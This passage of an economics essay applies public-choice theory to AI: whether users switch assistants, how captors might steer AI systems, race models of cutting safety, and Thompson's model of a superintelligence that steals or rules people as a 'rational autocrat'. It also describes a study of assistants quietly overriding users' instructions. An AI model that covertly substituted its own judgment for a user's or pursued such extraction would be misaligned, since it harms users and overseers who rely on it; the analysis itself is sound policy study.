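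*Localizing Development*, a World Bank book, warns that perceptions follow actual corruption less closely in countries where corruption is high, which makes indexes of perceived corruption less reliable there. *Political decentralization and corruption* (Fan, Lin and Treisman, 2009) used a survey that asked firms in 80 countries about their own experience of bribery. Firms reported more bribery in countries with more tiers of government and, for a given local revenue, more local public employees. They reported less where local or central governments collected a larger share of national income. Fan and colleagues suspect that as government grows more complex, officials seek bribes without coordinating with one another.

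These findings can be reconciled. Fisman and Gatti measured local government spending, and residents can move from one local government to another. Tiers of government overlap, so someone who lives under a town, a province and a national government answers to all three and cannot leave one while keeping the others.

Even so, side-by-side competition did poorly in a more direct test. In separate work covering up to 166 countries, Treisman found that smaller local jurisdictions, which should compete harder for investment, were associated with higher perceived corruption. None of these studies measured how easily people or firms could move, which is what matters in the theory, so they test it only loosely. But they do give a reason to doubt that breaking an authority into smaller pieces will restrain it on its own.

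### Whether AI users leave

Switching chatbots takes far less effort than moving to another town, and two surveys from 2026 suggest that many people use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports 388 survey responses collected in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 active users who gave full answers about which systems they used, 82.4 percent had used at least two in the past six months, and 52.9 percent had used three or more.

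Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another main system, 11 of them from ChatGPT. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25 percent price rise, 43.5 percent said they would keep their plan, 21.7 percent would downgrade, 20.3 percent would switch to a competitor and 14.5 percent would stop using AI tools.

The three systems with the highest satisfaction ratings scored almost identically, at 3.80 out of 5 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which suggests that users would lose little quality by switching among them. Gemini, which more respondents used than Claude or DeepSeek, scored 3.51. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since anybody can open another browser tab. Their sample doesn't support that conclusion for the general public, because nearly 80 percent of respondents used AI every day or almost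 every day, and many were software developers. Habit may also affect satisfaction. People whose first AI system was ChatGPT gave it 4.16, while those who came to it after trying another gave it 2.82. The gap is large, although the second group may simply have had reasons to prefer something else.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou 2026) offers better evidence on ordinary users. In June 2026, Jennifer Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. She recruited them from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population of AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, much as in the other survey, but only about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks. The 43 percent figure is probably the better guide to how many users could leave without much trouble, since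 those people already have a working alternative.

Mobile users, who can leave at low cost, don't necessarily protect the others. Suppose a system has 10 million users, and leaving would cost $2 for 43 percent of them and $18 for the rest. A captor who has to treat all users alike can set the bias at 2, keep everyone and earn $200 million. Setting it at 6 drives away the 4.3 million mobile users but earns $342 million from those who remain, so the captor chooses the higher bias. With these leaving costs, mobile users protect the rest only if they make up more than two thirds of the total.

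AI systems can also treat each person differently, while towns find it much harder to tax residents according to how attached they are to the town. If the captor could tell the two groups apart, it could bring in $428 million by applying mild bias to one and strong bias to the other.

Users moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026 after the products' makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, took different positions on military work for the Pentagon. Andrews (2026) reports in *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* that Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. Anthropic said it had record daily sign-ups, its free users had grown by more than 60 percent since January, and its paying subscribers had more than doubled.

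Despite the headline, Andrews gives no count of people who left ChatGPT. Many people use several assistants, so opening a Claude account doesn't necessarily mean leaving ChatGPT. Her article came out in March, too early to tell whether the new Claude users stayed. In Zou's survey three months later, ChatGPT was still the main assistant of 58 percent of users, but without a comparable earlier survey, we can't tell how many people had left and returned. The episode is decent evidence that many people will try a rival within days when they object to something a developer has done in public.

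### Memory, tools and the workplace

Leaving may get harder as assistants learn more about their users. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how long-standing users who switch have to teach the new system every preference again, and how the loss is also emotional if they confided in the old one about their relationships or how they cope with stress. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls AI memory the most potent form of lock-in so far, ahead of business software. Neither work measured what users would pay to keep their memory. In the running example, memory worth $10 a year to each user would raise the cost of leaving from $8 to $18 and the total prize from $4 billion to $6 billion. Memory that users cannot take with them has the same role as land in Epple and Zelenitz's towns.

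*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that AI agents can increasingly do the work of switching providers, such as converting data and testing connections, so lock-in that consisted only of this work should disappear. Lock-in lasts where the old provider won't export context or other people refuse to move at the same time. Andrews reports that people who switched to Claude could bring their chat histories and prompts with them.

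Some users may not bother to leave. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), which argues that people should hold their own data and let AI agents work on it, concedes that downloading the data and paying to process it may be more than most users will put up with. It treats this as a temporary engineering problem, but a developer that profits from users staying has little reason to solve it quickly. Brennan and Buchanan's point about guaranteeing free movement therefore applies here. A legal right to export one's data in a form that rivals can read would make leaving easier, and it would protect even people who never use it, because a captor has to allow for the possibility that they might.

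Businesses face a different obstacle to switching. Fideres, an economic consultancy, argues that a company that commits to one AI model builds workflows, connectors and custom agents around it and trains its staff to use them, so a rival has to be dramatically better to justify the change. Switching is harder still when the provider also controls other software the company uses. Microsoft's Copilot works directly inside Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants that connect to the same programs can mostly only read from them. A company that chooses a rival's model because it seems less biased may therefore lose useful functions. Fideres leaves open whether AI will weaken this lock-in by translating workflows from one provider's tools to another's. Businesses can also run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, on their own machines.

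### What leaving cannot punish

Users leave only over bias that they notice. Suppose they notice a quarter of what it costs them, and leaving costs $8. They then stay until the bias costs them $32, so the captor can set d at 8, and the prize over all competing systems is $8 billion. A lone planner's captor could also take more from these users, $20 billion in this example, so competition still removes 60 percent of the prize. But the remaining $8 billion is almost as much as a lone planner's captor could take if users noticed all of the bias.

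A captor can also choose the kind of bias that is hardest to see. Zou's survey estimated, from choices between hypothetical subscription plans, that users would pay $6.46 a month to avoid labeled sponsored answers. Users would struggle to notice if an assistant left a product out of a comparison or described one tax proposal slightly more warmly than another. People who don't know about a practice rarely act on it. More than 80 percent of Zou's respondents were concerned about what happens to their conversations, yet about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant's maker trained models on them. Those who knew the policy used more privacy tools, and knowing the policy predicted the use of these tools better than concern did.

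*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) comes closer to hidden steering, with an experiment on assistants that use what they remember about a person to override that person's current instruction. When an assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but what they sent matched what they had asked for. When it quietly substituted its own content, people completed the task as usual but sent something less faithful to their intentions. The study did not involve sponsors or ask whether anyone would change assistants, but people who carry on as normal after a substitution are unlikely to leave because of it.

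The option to leave does not protect people harmed through someone else's use of an AI system. Tiebout's model assumes that one town's services do not affect its neighbours, and much of what a captor might want from an AI system breaks that assumption. If a shopping assistant hides small manufacturers in favour of equally good products from a sponsor, shoppers lose nothing and have no reason to leave, and the manufacturers gain nothing by cancelling their own subscriptions.

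Users may even prefer a system that harms outsiders. In Brennan and Buchanan's tax example, citizens of Bermuda would happily let their government tax hotel rooms, because foreigners pay most of the bill. They note that if every country does this, everyone may end up worse off, but no country can safely stop alone. An AI negotiator that deceives the other side for its user would likewise gain customers.

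People also leave over restrictions that protect others. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 26 of 170 comments about frustrations concerned refusals and filtering, the second most common complaint after made-up facts, and users of Grok, xAI's assistant, rated its looser content policy as their main reason for choosing it. Some of those refusals were no doubt silly. But a developer that loses customers over a refusal to help with fraud faces the same pressure as one that loses them over bias. A region has a similar problem when it loses residents because it pays for a service the whole country enjoys.

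People often do not choose the AI systems that affect them. In Zou's survey, only 28 percent of Copilot users with a paid plan paid for it themselves, and the rest got it through an employer or school. An employer can change supplier, but it will do so for its own reasons. It may well be pleased with a system that ranks staff for promotion and is biased towards people who never ask for a raise. An employee who objects has to change jobs, which is much harder than changing chatbots.

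People who are arrested can't choose which AI system the police use to assess them, and defendants can't choose which one their judge consults. Their only way out would have been to live somewhere else beforehand. Having several suppliers might help a police force get a better price without giving the people it arrests any way out.

Brennan and Buchanan reached a similar conclusion about taxation. They wanted the tightest constitutional limits on national governments, because movement between regions does almost nothing to restrain them, and were willing to let towns tax more freely because residents can leave. By the same reasoning, a system that police or courts impose on people needs explicit limits on its objective, and those people need a right to challenge its decisions, even if a dozen companies compete to supply it.

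## When several controllers take more than one

People who cannot leave an AI system still have some protection, because a captor who takes too much this year will have less to take next year. This gives the captor an encompassing interest in their prosperity. Several captors taking from the same people may hold back less. Economists worked out both points while studying dictators and corrupt officials, and their results make up the public choice case for a single controller.

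### Bandits who settle down

Warlords controlled much of China in the 1920s, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, since anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then stop producing, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. Because he gains when their income rises, which Olson calls having an encompassing interest, he also has a reason to pay for order and other public goods that raise it.

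Suppose people produce 100 when nobody taxes them and 100(1 − t) at tax rate t, because they work less as the rate rises. A ruler who lives only on taxes collects 100t(1 − t). This peaks at 25, when the rate is 50 percent and output has fallen to 50. Now suppose the ruler also earns a share F of the income left after tax, perhaps by owning farms. The ruler's total income is

100(1 − t) · [t + F(1 − t)]

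Raising the rate stops paying when 1 − 2t = 2F(1 − t), which gives

t = (1 − 2F) / (2 − 2F)

When F is zero, the ruler's best tax rate is 50 percent. When F is 0.25, it is 33 percent, and output rises to 66.7. The ruler then collects 22.2 in tax and earns 11.1 from the farms, for a total of 33.3, more than a 50 percent rate would bring. When F is 0.5, the best rate is zero. McGuire and Olson prove in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that a democratic majority earning income in the market takes less for itself than an autocrat would. If the majority earns a large enough share, it takes nothing, and they call such a majority "super-encompassing".

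Olson's general rule is that a group stops taking when its last dollar costs the country the reciprocal of the group's share of national income. A ruling group that receives a third of the country's income stops when its last dollar costs the country three dollars. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until each dollar it wins costs the country at least $100.

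This matters for a single AI planner because it can have many captors, such as the industries that try to shape its goal, its variables and its data. Each is a small lobby with a tiny stake in the whole. Olson's argument favours a single captor, which a single system does not guarantee.

Rival systems can also reduce spending on projects that benefit the whole country. A ruler who takes half of everyone's income gets half of any increase, and so pays for flood defences until the last dollar spent raises national income by $2. Suppose instead that four captors each control a system serving a quarter of the population, and each takes half of its own users' income. Each receives an eighth of any benefit spread evenly across the country, and so stops spending when the last dollar raises national income by $8. Many worthwhile projects would go unfunded unless the four agreed to share the cost.

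Even under a single ruler, though, people in the example with F at zero keep only 25 of the 100 they could have produced. Olson points out that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected as much tax as they could.

### Permits that compete and permits that add up

In *Corruption* (1993), Shleifer and Vishny argue that weak governments that do not control their agencies have very high corruption. Their argument depends on whether the officials sell the same thing or different things that people need together.

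Suppose that 100 − P firms will pay for permission to trade when the bribes total P. An official who controls every permit does best by charging 50, which 50 firms pay, and collects 2,500. Now suppose that each firm needs permits from two agencies that set their bribes separately. Each agency does best by charging (100 − q)/2 when the other charges q, so both end up charging 33.3. A firm then pays 66.7 in all, only 33.3 firms trade, and the agencies collect 2,222 between them. Together they charge more than the single official and earn less, because each ignores the bribes the other loses when a higher price drives firms away.

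If both agencies issue the same permit, a firm needs only one agency's approval and goes to whichever asks for the smaller bribe. Each agency gains by undercutting the other, so the bribe falls towards zero.

The arithmetic for the two required permits also applies to two rulers who tax the same people without consulting each other. In the earlier example, each would set a rate of a third. Output would fall to 33.3, and together they would collect two thirds of it, or 22.2, instead of the 25 a single ruler would collect. Nine such rulers would take 90 percent of an output of 10. This may help explain why firms in the survey by Fan, Lin and Treisman reported more bribery in countries with more tiers of government.

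Shleifer and Vishny also argue that bribery does more damage than taxation because officials have to keep it secret. A captor of an AI system usually has to hide how it steers the system too, so it may choose a hidden bias even when an open fee would raise the same money with less harm to users.

### Which parts of the AI industry compete

Rival AI models are like two offices that issue the same permit, since a user who dislikes one can use another. But an app built on a model also needs a cloud provider to run it, chips for that provider's data centres and, on a phone, an app store to distribute it. If one party controls any of these layers, every developer has to meet its terms, whichever model they choose.

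The table applies the permit example to these four layers. It assumes that competition at a layer drives the charge there to zero, that a different captor controls each remaining layer, and that the number of uses people buy is 100 minus the total charge. Users' gain is what the service is worth to them minus what they pay.

| Layers with a single controller | Total charge per use | Uses bought | Captors' total take | Users' gain |
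| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 | 313 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 0 | about 0 | about 100 | about 0 | about 5,000 |

Competition among models moves the industry from the first row to the second. Users gain a little, but the prize grows from 1,600 to 1,875 because the captors of the other three layers raise their charges enough to replace most of the model layer's charge. Each further layer that becomes competitive makes the remaining captured layers more valuable, until the last one becomes competitive and the prize collapses. The exact figures depend on the assumed demand, but the direction should hold for most demand curves, because separately controlled layers together charge more than would maximize their combined profit, and the excess shrinks as their number falls. Competition among models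 can therefore increase the total prize if the other layers stay captured.

A captor who controlled all four layers would charge 50, as in the fourth row. Users would do much better than under four separate captors, but the single prize would also attract more spending. If four equal bidders compete for each prize, they spend three quarters of its value, which is 1,875 for the single prize and 1,200 in total for the four separate ones. Even after subtracting that waste, captors and users together keep 1,875 under the single captor and only 600 under the four, compared with about 5,000 when every layer is competitive. In this example, a single captor is better than several separate ones but much worse than competition at every layer.

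How far this applies depends on what a captor at each layer can do. A company that controls chips can charge a high price, but it can't easily make an assistant praise a sponsor's kettle. An app store can refuse an app or demand changes to it, and a cloud provider can threaten to cut a developer off, so both have some power to steer an assistant. Companies may therefore be able to steer assistants at fewer layers than those where they can charge high prices, which makes profits at each layer a poor measure of how many captors a user's assistant could have.

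The overcharging also depends on users leaving gradually. If every user left at the same point, two captors who knew that point would both avoid pushing past it, since they would lose everyone. Real users leave at different points, and a captor who drives a few away may not care that another captor loses their business too.

### A superintelligence with something to lose

Thompson applies both the bandit argument and the moving-away argument to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans. The system might want only to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

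At first, a government can still punish the system by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing, or cutting off its internet access. If punishing a theft would harm people less than tolerating it, the threat is believable and the system buys its zinc; otherwise, it steals. People would thus tolerate some small thefts, much as they tolerate some crime.

Next, the system becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each of which can steal only in its own area. Every period, it can take everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival for good. Let S be what it gets from taking everything, T what it gets from skimming, and s what it gets each period after people have left. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much it values income next period relative to income now. Skimming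 pays when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, δ has to be at least two thirds.

In the third case people are trapped, because the system has no equally strong rivals, because the rivals collude or because people cannot escape. Taking everything still reduces later income, this time because people have less reason to produce zinc. The system holds back under the same condition as before. Thompson calls such a system a rational autocrat, and argues that even a system that enslaved people would feed, heal and educate them if that raised what it could extract over time.

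Thompson concludes that people are worse off without rivals, but in the model's payoffs this is true only when the system is impatient. A patient system skims T from people whether or not it has rivals, because Thompson sets T in advance and does not let it vary with how easily people can leave. Rivals help after an impatient system has taken everything, when people can escape to one that takes less. The model assumes that the rival takes less, and Thompson suggests that it might need less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing. The claim that competing captors take less than a single one needs the fuller reasoning about exit, in which the amount taken depends on how hard it is to leave.

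In the last case, the system has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. To get more zinc, the system has to pay in advance, which it does if it values later income highly enough. For instance, if trade is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 6, it has to value a later payoff at least 60 percent as much as an immediate one. A less patient system leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

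Thompson suggests that this case could arise when many AI systems each have a weak claim to the same zinc, which makes it the closest of the four to Olson's roving bandits. But the model contains only one system. If there were several, one could pay in advance and another could steal the zinc before delivery. Knowing this, the first might not pay, and people would be stuck at subsistence. Thompson's optimistic result for the worst case therefore seems to require someone who can keep other thieves away.

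### How long a captor expects to last

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, people cannot leave it, and the system cares little about the future. Thompson thinks the third condition is unlikely because a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. It would expect most of its existence to lie ahead, so it would be patient.

However, a long life is of little use to a captor who expects to lose control. Olson points out that a ruler with one year left gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He thinks this is why subjects had good reason to sincerely wish the king a long life, and why dynasties were popular even though a king's son was rarely the best person for the job. A superintelligence that expected a newer system to displace it would have the incentives of a king without an heir, even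 if it had backups.

The contest for control can shorten a human captor's horizon in the same way. Suppose four equal bidders repeat Tullock's lottery every year, and last year's winner has no advantage. Each winner then has a one-in-four chance of keeping control the next year. Even a perfectly patient captor would value next year's income at only a quarter of this year's, below the two thirds that skimming requires in the example, so it would take everything now. A captor who could never lose control would take only 40 a year, but it would keep taking that indefinitely because nobody could remove it.

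Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the short term, because such systems seem less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a powerful system with no interest in the future has no reason to hold back. But the warning applies to a system people have already lost control of, and the proposal is meant to prevent that loss of control.

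Thompson argues that a superintelligence might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people would then produce more. Olson doubts that an autocrat can make such a commitment convincingly, since no judge in the country can overrule him. He notes that history has no example of a long line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property. An AI planner could in principle commit itself more convincingly than a king if outsiders could read its objective and verify that nobody had changed it. That would require a check that the captor does not control, and there may be none when there is only one controller.

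Some rulers are not trying to maximise their income. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as exceptions. Olson partly allows for this, saying that autocrats harm society mainly through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, which took a large part of the Soviet Union's output. But a ruler who wants military power still has some reason to keep the economy productive, while someone who captures an AI planner to remake society according to a doctrine may be willing to let output fall a long way.

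### If the captor no longer needs people

The bandit and the superintelligence hold back because they want what people will produce next year. A captor whose AI systems could do all the work might not want what people produce. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI's impact could differ from that of earlier automation because AI automates cognitive tasks, spreads worldwide and has many uses.

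Thompson's answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might make zinc more efficiently than people, but its computing time could be far more valuable for interstellar engineering. It would then gain more by letting people make the zinc and taking a share.

This answer works if human labour is all that the captor gives up or gains. People also need land, energy and food, and a captor may have another use for the land and energy. In the tax example, the ruler collects 25 a year from people. If machines could earn 10 a year with the land and power that people use, the ruler does better to leave people there. If better machines could earn 30, the ruler does better to take the land, even though people are just as productive as before. Olson describes something similar among early hunter-gatherers,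 who had little reason to keep slaves because a captive did not produce enough beyond subsistence to be worth guarding. Low productivity protects people from a captor only if the captor has no use for their land.

The interest could also weaken long before it disappears. Suppose a captor earns 975 a year from machines and 25 from taxing people. The tax rate that raises the most revenue is still 50 percent, so a captor who only wanted money would behave as before. But if human output collapsed, the captor would lose only 2.5 percent of its income. A mild fear of revolt, or a dislike of some group, could easily outweigh that loss. Spending on schools and hospitals would shrink too, since the captor profits from it only if healthier and better-educated people produce enough extra to tax.

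Thompson briefly argues that a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal. It might still do great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution, and Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But this works only if they have something the system wants, and a system that doesn't need their resources may not need their money or labour either.

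Unlike the paperclip maker, a human captor may want people around for reasons other than their output, such as company, votes, soldiers or admiration. An extremely wealthy captor might also lose little by leaving everyone else alone, and Carvalho thinks it possible that AI will create a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom. But whether a captor would choose to leave people alone depends on its character, which the public choice argument was meant to avoid relying on.

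Competition does not solve the problem. Rival captors hold back because they want to keep their users, but losing users does not hurt a captor who wants nothing they produce. Being able to leave would still help people reach a system run for their benefit, but it would no longer restrain the other captors. Of the protections in Thompson's paper, only punishment works on a captor who needs nothing from people, and a government can punish such a captor only while it can still cut off the captor's electricity, computing or money.

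## Races to build and failures of coordination

Before people can choose among competing AI systems, companies have to build them, and each company gains by finishing first. Testing a system for dangers takes time and computing power, so a company that tests less can finish sooner. If its rivals respond by testing less too, all of them take risks that none would have taken without competition.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

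Later work still builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

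A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, the teams are close in ability, so a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e to the team if the system is safe, which happens with probability s, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

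s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and a disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and a disaster follows 80 percent of the time. A team gains the same amount by cutting safety however many teams compete, but in a crowded race it is less likely to win, so it bears less of the risk it adds.

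The result also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The second team then gains nothing by taking enough risk to overtake. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few cases.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everything |
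| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. AI developers publish benchmark scores with their releases, so the last column probably fits them best.

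In their model of an AI race, Armstrong and colleagues assume that one system wins outright and that only the winner's precautions matter. They recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they also suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims.

### Racing for something with negative value

In the Armstrong model, a team's payoff never falls below zero, so racing always has some appeal. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask whether firms would race even if they expected the result to be bad for them. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it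 goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms still race. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, a catastrophe would cost every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. Winning the race for certain is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300, or −60. But a firm that stays out while others race still faces the same risk of catastrophe, and expects −120. Joining with a 50 percent chance of winning raises that to −90, so the firm joins.

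Wioletta Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

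Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine four policies, each of which improves welfare in some circumstances. Only one, consolidation, requires fewer private firms in the race. Limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI, but with few firms they can also make it more dangerous, because firms with more resources would have put some of them into safety. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious public project could encourage private developers to take more care.

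Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses the moment of deployment. Two players can deploy a system worth V. Deploying first costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The runner-up receives a share S of the value. The two payoffs are

- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. A player gains by going first whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

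Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 200 and the runner-up gets nothing. Each player rushes to deploy once the system is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has positive value for that player only above 62.5, and for the two players together only above 112.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

A player who trusts its own precautions more than its rival's is even more eager to deploy. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, Tan's formula gives a threshold below zero, so it would deploy a worthless system just to stop the rival from going first.

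All this assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out when you compare deploying with waiting.

### Whether two rivals are worse than ten

Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players choose how many restrictions to put on a technology, and only the most reckless choice determines the chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, a Tullock lottery decides the winner, and players who imposed fewer restrictions get more tickets.

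With n players, the gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is also the fraction of the prize that each bidder spends in Tullock's contest. It is 0.25 with two players, 0.22 with three and 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two is the most dangerous number of rivals whenever the prize is worth less than the loss from the catastrophe. If the prize is worth more, the most dangerous number is three or higher.

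In this model, every player ends up as reckless as the one who most wants to win would choose to be. An ordinary extra rival would lower the risk, but one who cares more about winning than anyone else could raise it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each lab runs its own risky system, so every lab adds some danger. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose what share of their computing power to devote to making systems more capable. In the model, two labs devote 11 percent, finish in about 28 months and have a 53 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Three labs devote half, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance. Four labs devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81 percent.

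These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate real risks. Li Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan also tested a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. In that version, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

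Whether more developers mean more danger therefore depends largely on where the danger comes from. Extra developers add risk if one unsafe system can ruin everybody and each developer might build it, but they make little difference or even help if all developers copy the most reckless one. No experiment has settled which case is more realistic, but real AI developers train separate systems and have accidents separately, which is closer to Gan's assumption.

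### The gap between winning and losing

A developer cuts corners because winning is better than losing, and the size of that difference matters at least as much as the number of rivals. In the Armstrong model, the difference is measured by enmity. Safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving enmity offsets doubling the number of teams.

In the running example, the ability to leave cut the value of steering all the systems from $10 billion to $4 billion. Suppose enmity between the teams falls by the same 60 percent, from 1 to 0.4. Five teams racing for the smaller prize then choose the same safety level as two teams racing for the larger one, since 5 × 0.4 equals 2 × 1. Having several AI systems adds racers but can also make losing more bearable, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

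A race for sole control is the worst case, because if the first developer becomes the planner for everybody, the losers have no customers, no say and no second chance. A runner-up loses only its lead if it can still build a system that people move to. The option to switch systems therefore reduces the pressure to race only if the winner cannot remove that option by shutting out its rivals.

Tan's equations suggest that the winner might have to share the value almost equally. With the figures above, the suicide region closes only when the runner-up gets about 44 percent. Gan finds that a smaller change, halving the prize's share of the industry's value from 50 to 25 percent, lowers the risk of catastrophe in the three-lab race from 75 to 49 percent.

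Gan also breaks down why the labs keep racing. Before accepting another month of delay, a lab requires it to remove 33 times as much danger as labs acting together would require. Most of the difference comes from the chance to take the prize from rivals, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds. But Gan fitted the strength of the contest to make the labs race, so this breakdown is partly built into the model. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap in risk between racing and coordinating.

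Developers could share the prize through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the Armstrong model, in which a team gets 1 − e when a rival succeeds. A promise that gave the losers a share would lower e. But developers would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise, even though nobody might be strong enough by then to enforce it.

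A windfall clause shares only money, so a captor who wants to decide how a society is run, and not merely to get rich, would still want to win. Sharing control as well, for instance by letting several systems continue to operate, deals with that motive more directly.

### Ways to slow down without merging

Developers could compete on safety as well as speed. A bank will pay extra for an AI system that does not leak its customers' data. But buyers have little reason to pay for safety that protects other people, as users' complaints about refusals suggested, and a catastrophe would also harm people who bought nothing. Competition will probably produce reliable systems sooner than systems that are safe for everyone.

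Regulation can slow a race while leaving the developers separate. In Gan's model, a common limit on research computing lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, even though the three labs still set their own objectives. That limit nearly halts research computing, allowing it only 0.06 percent of computing power, and stretches the takeoff period to 69 months. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the risk would still fall to 47 percent.

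A rule about safety spending reduces risk less than a limit on speed does. Suppose a regulator makes each lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 percent. The labs respond by putting all the rest into research, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Limits on speed create their own enforcement and antitrust problems, but they don't require anyone to own all the systems.

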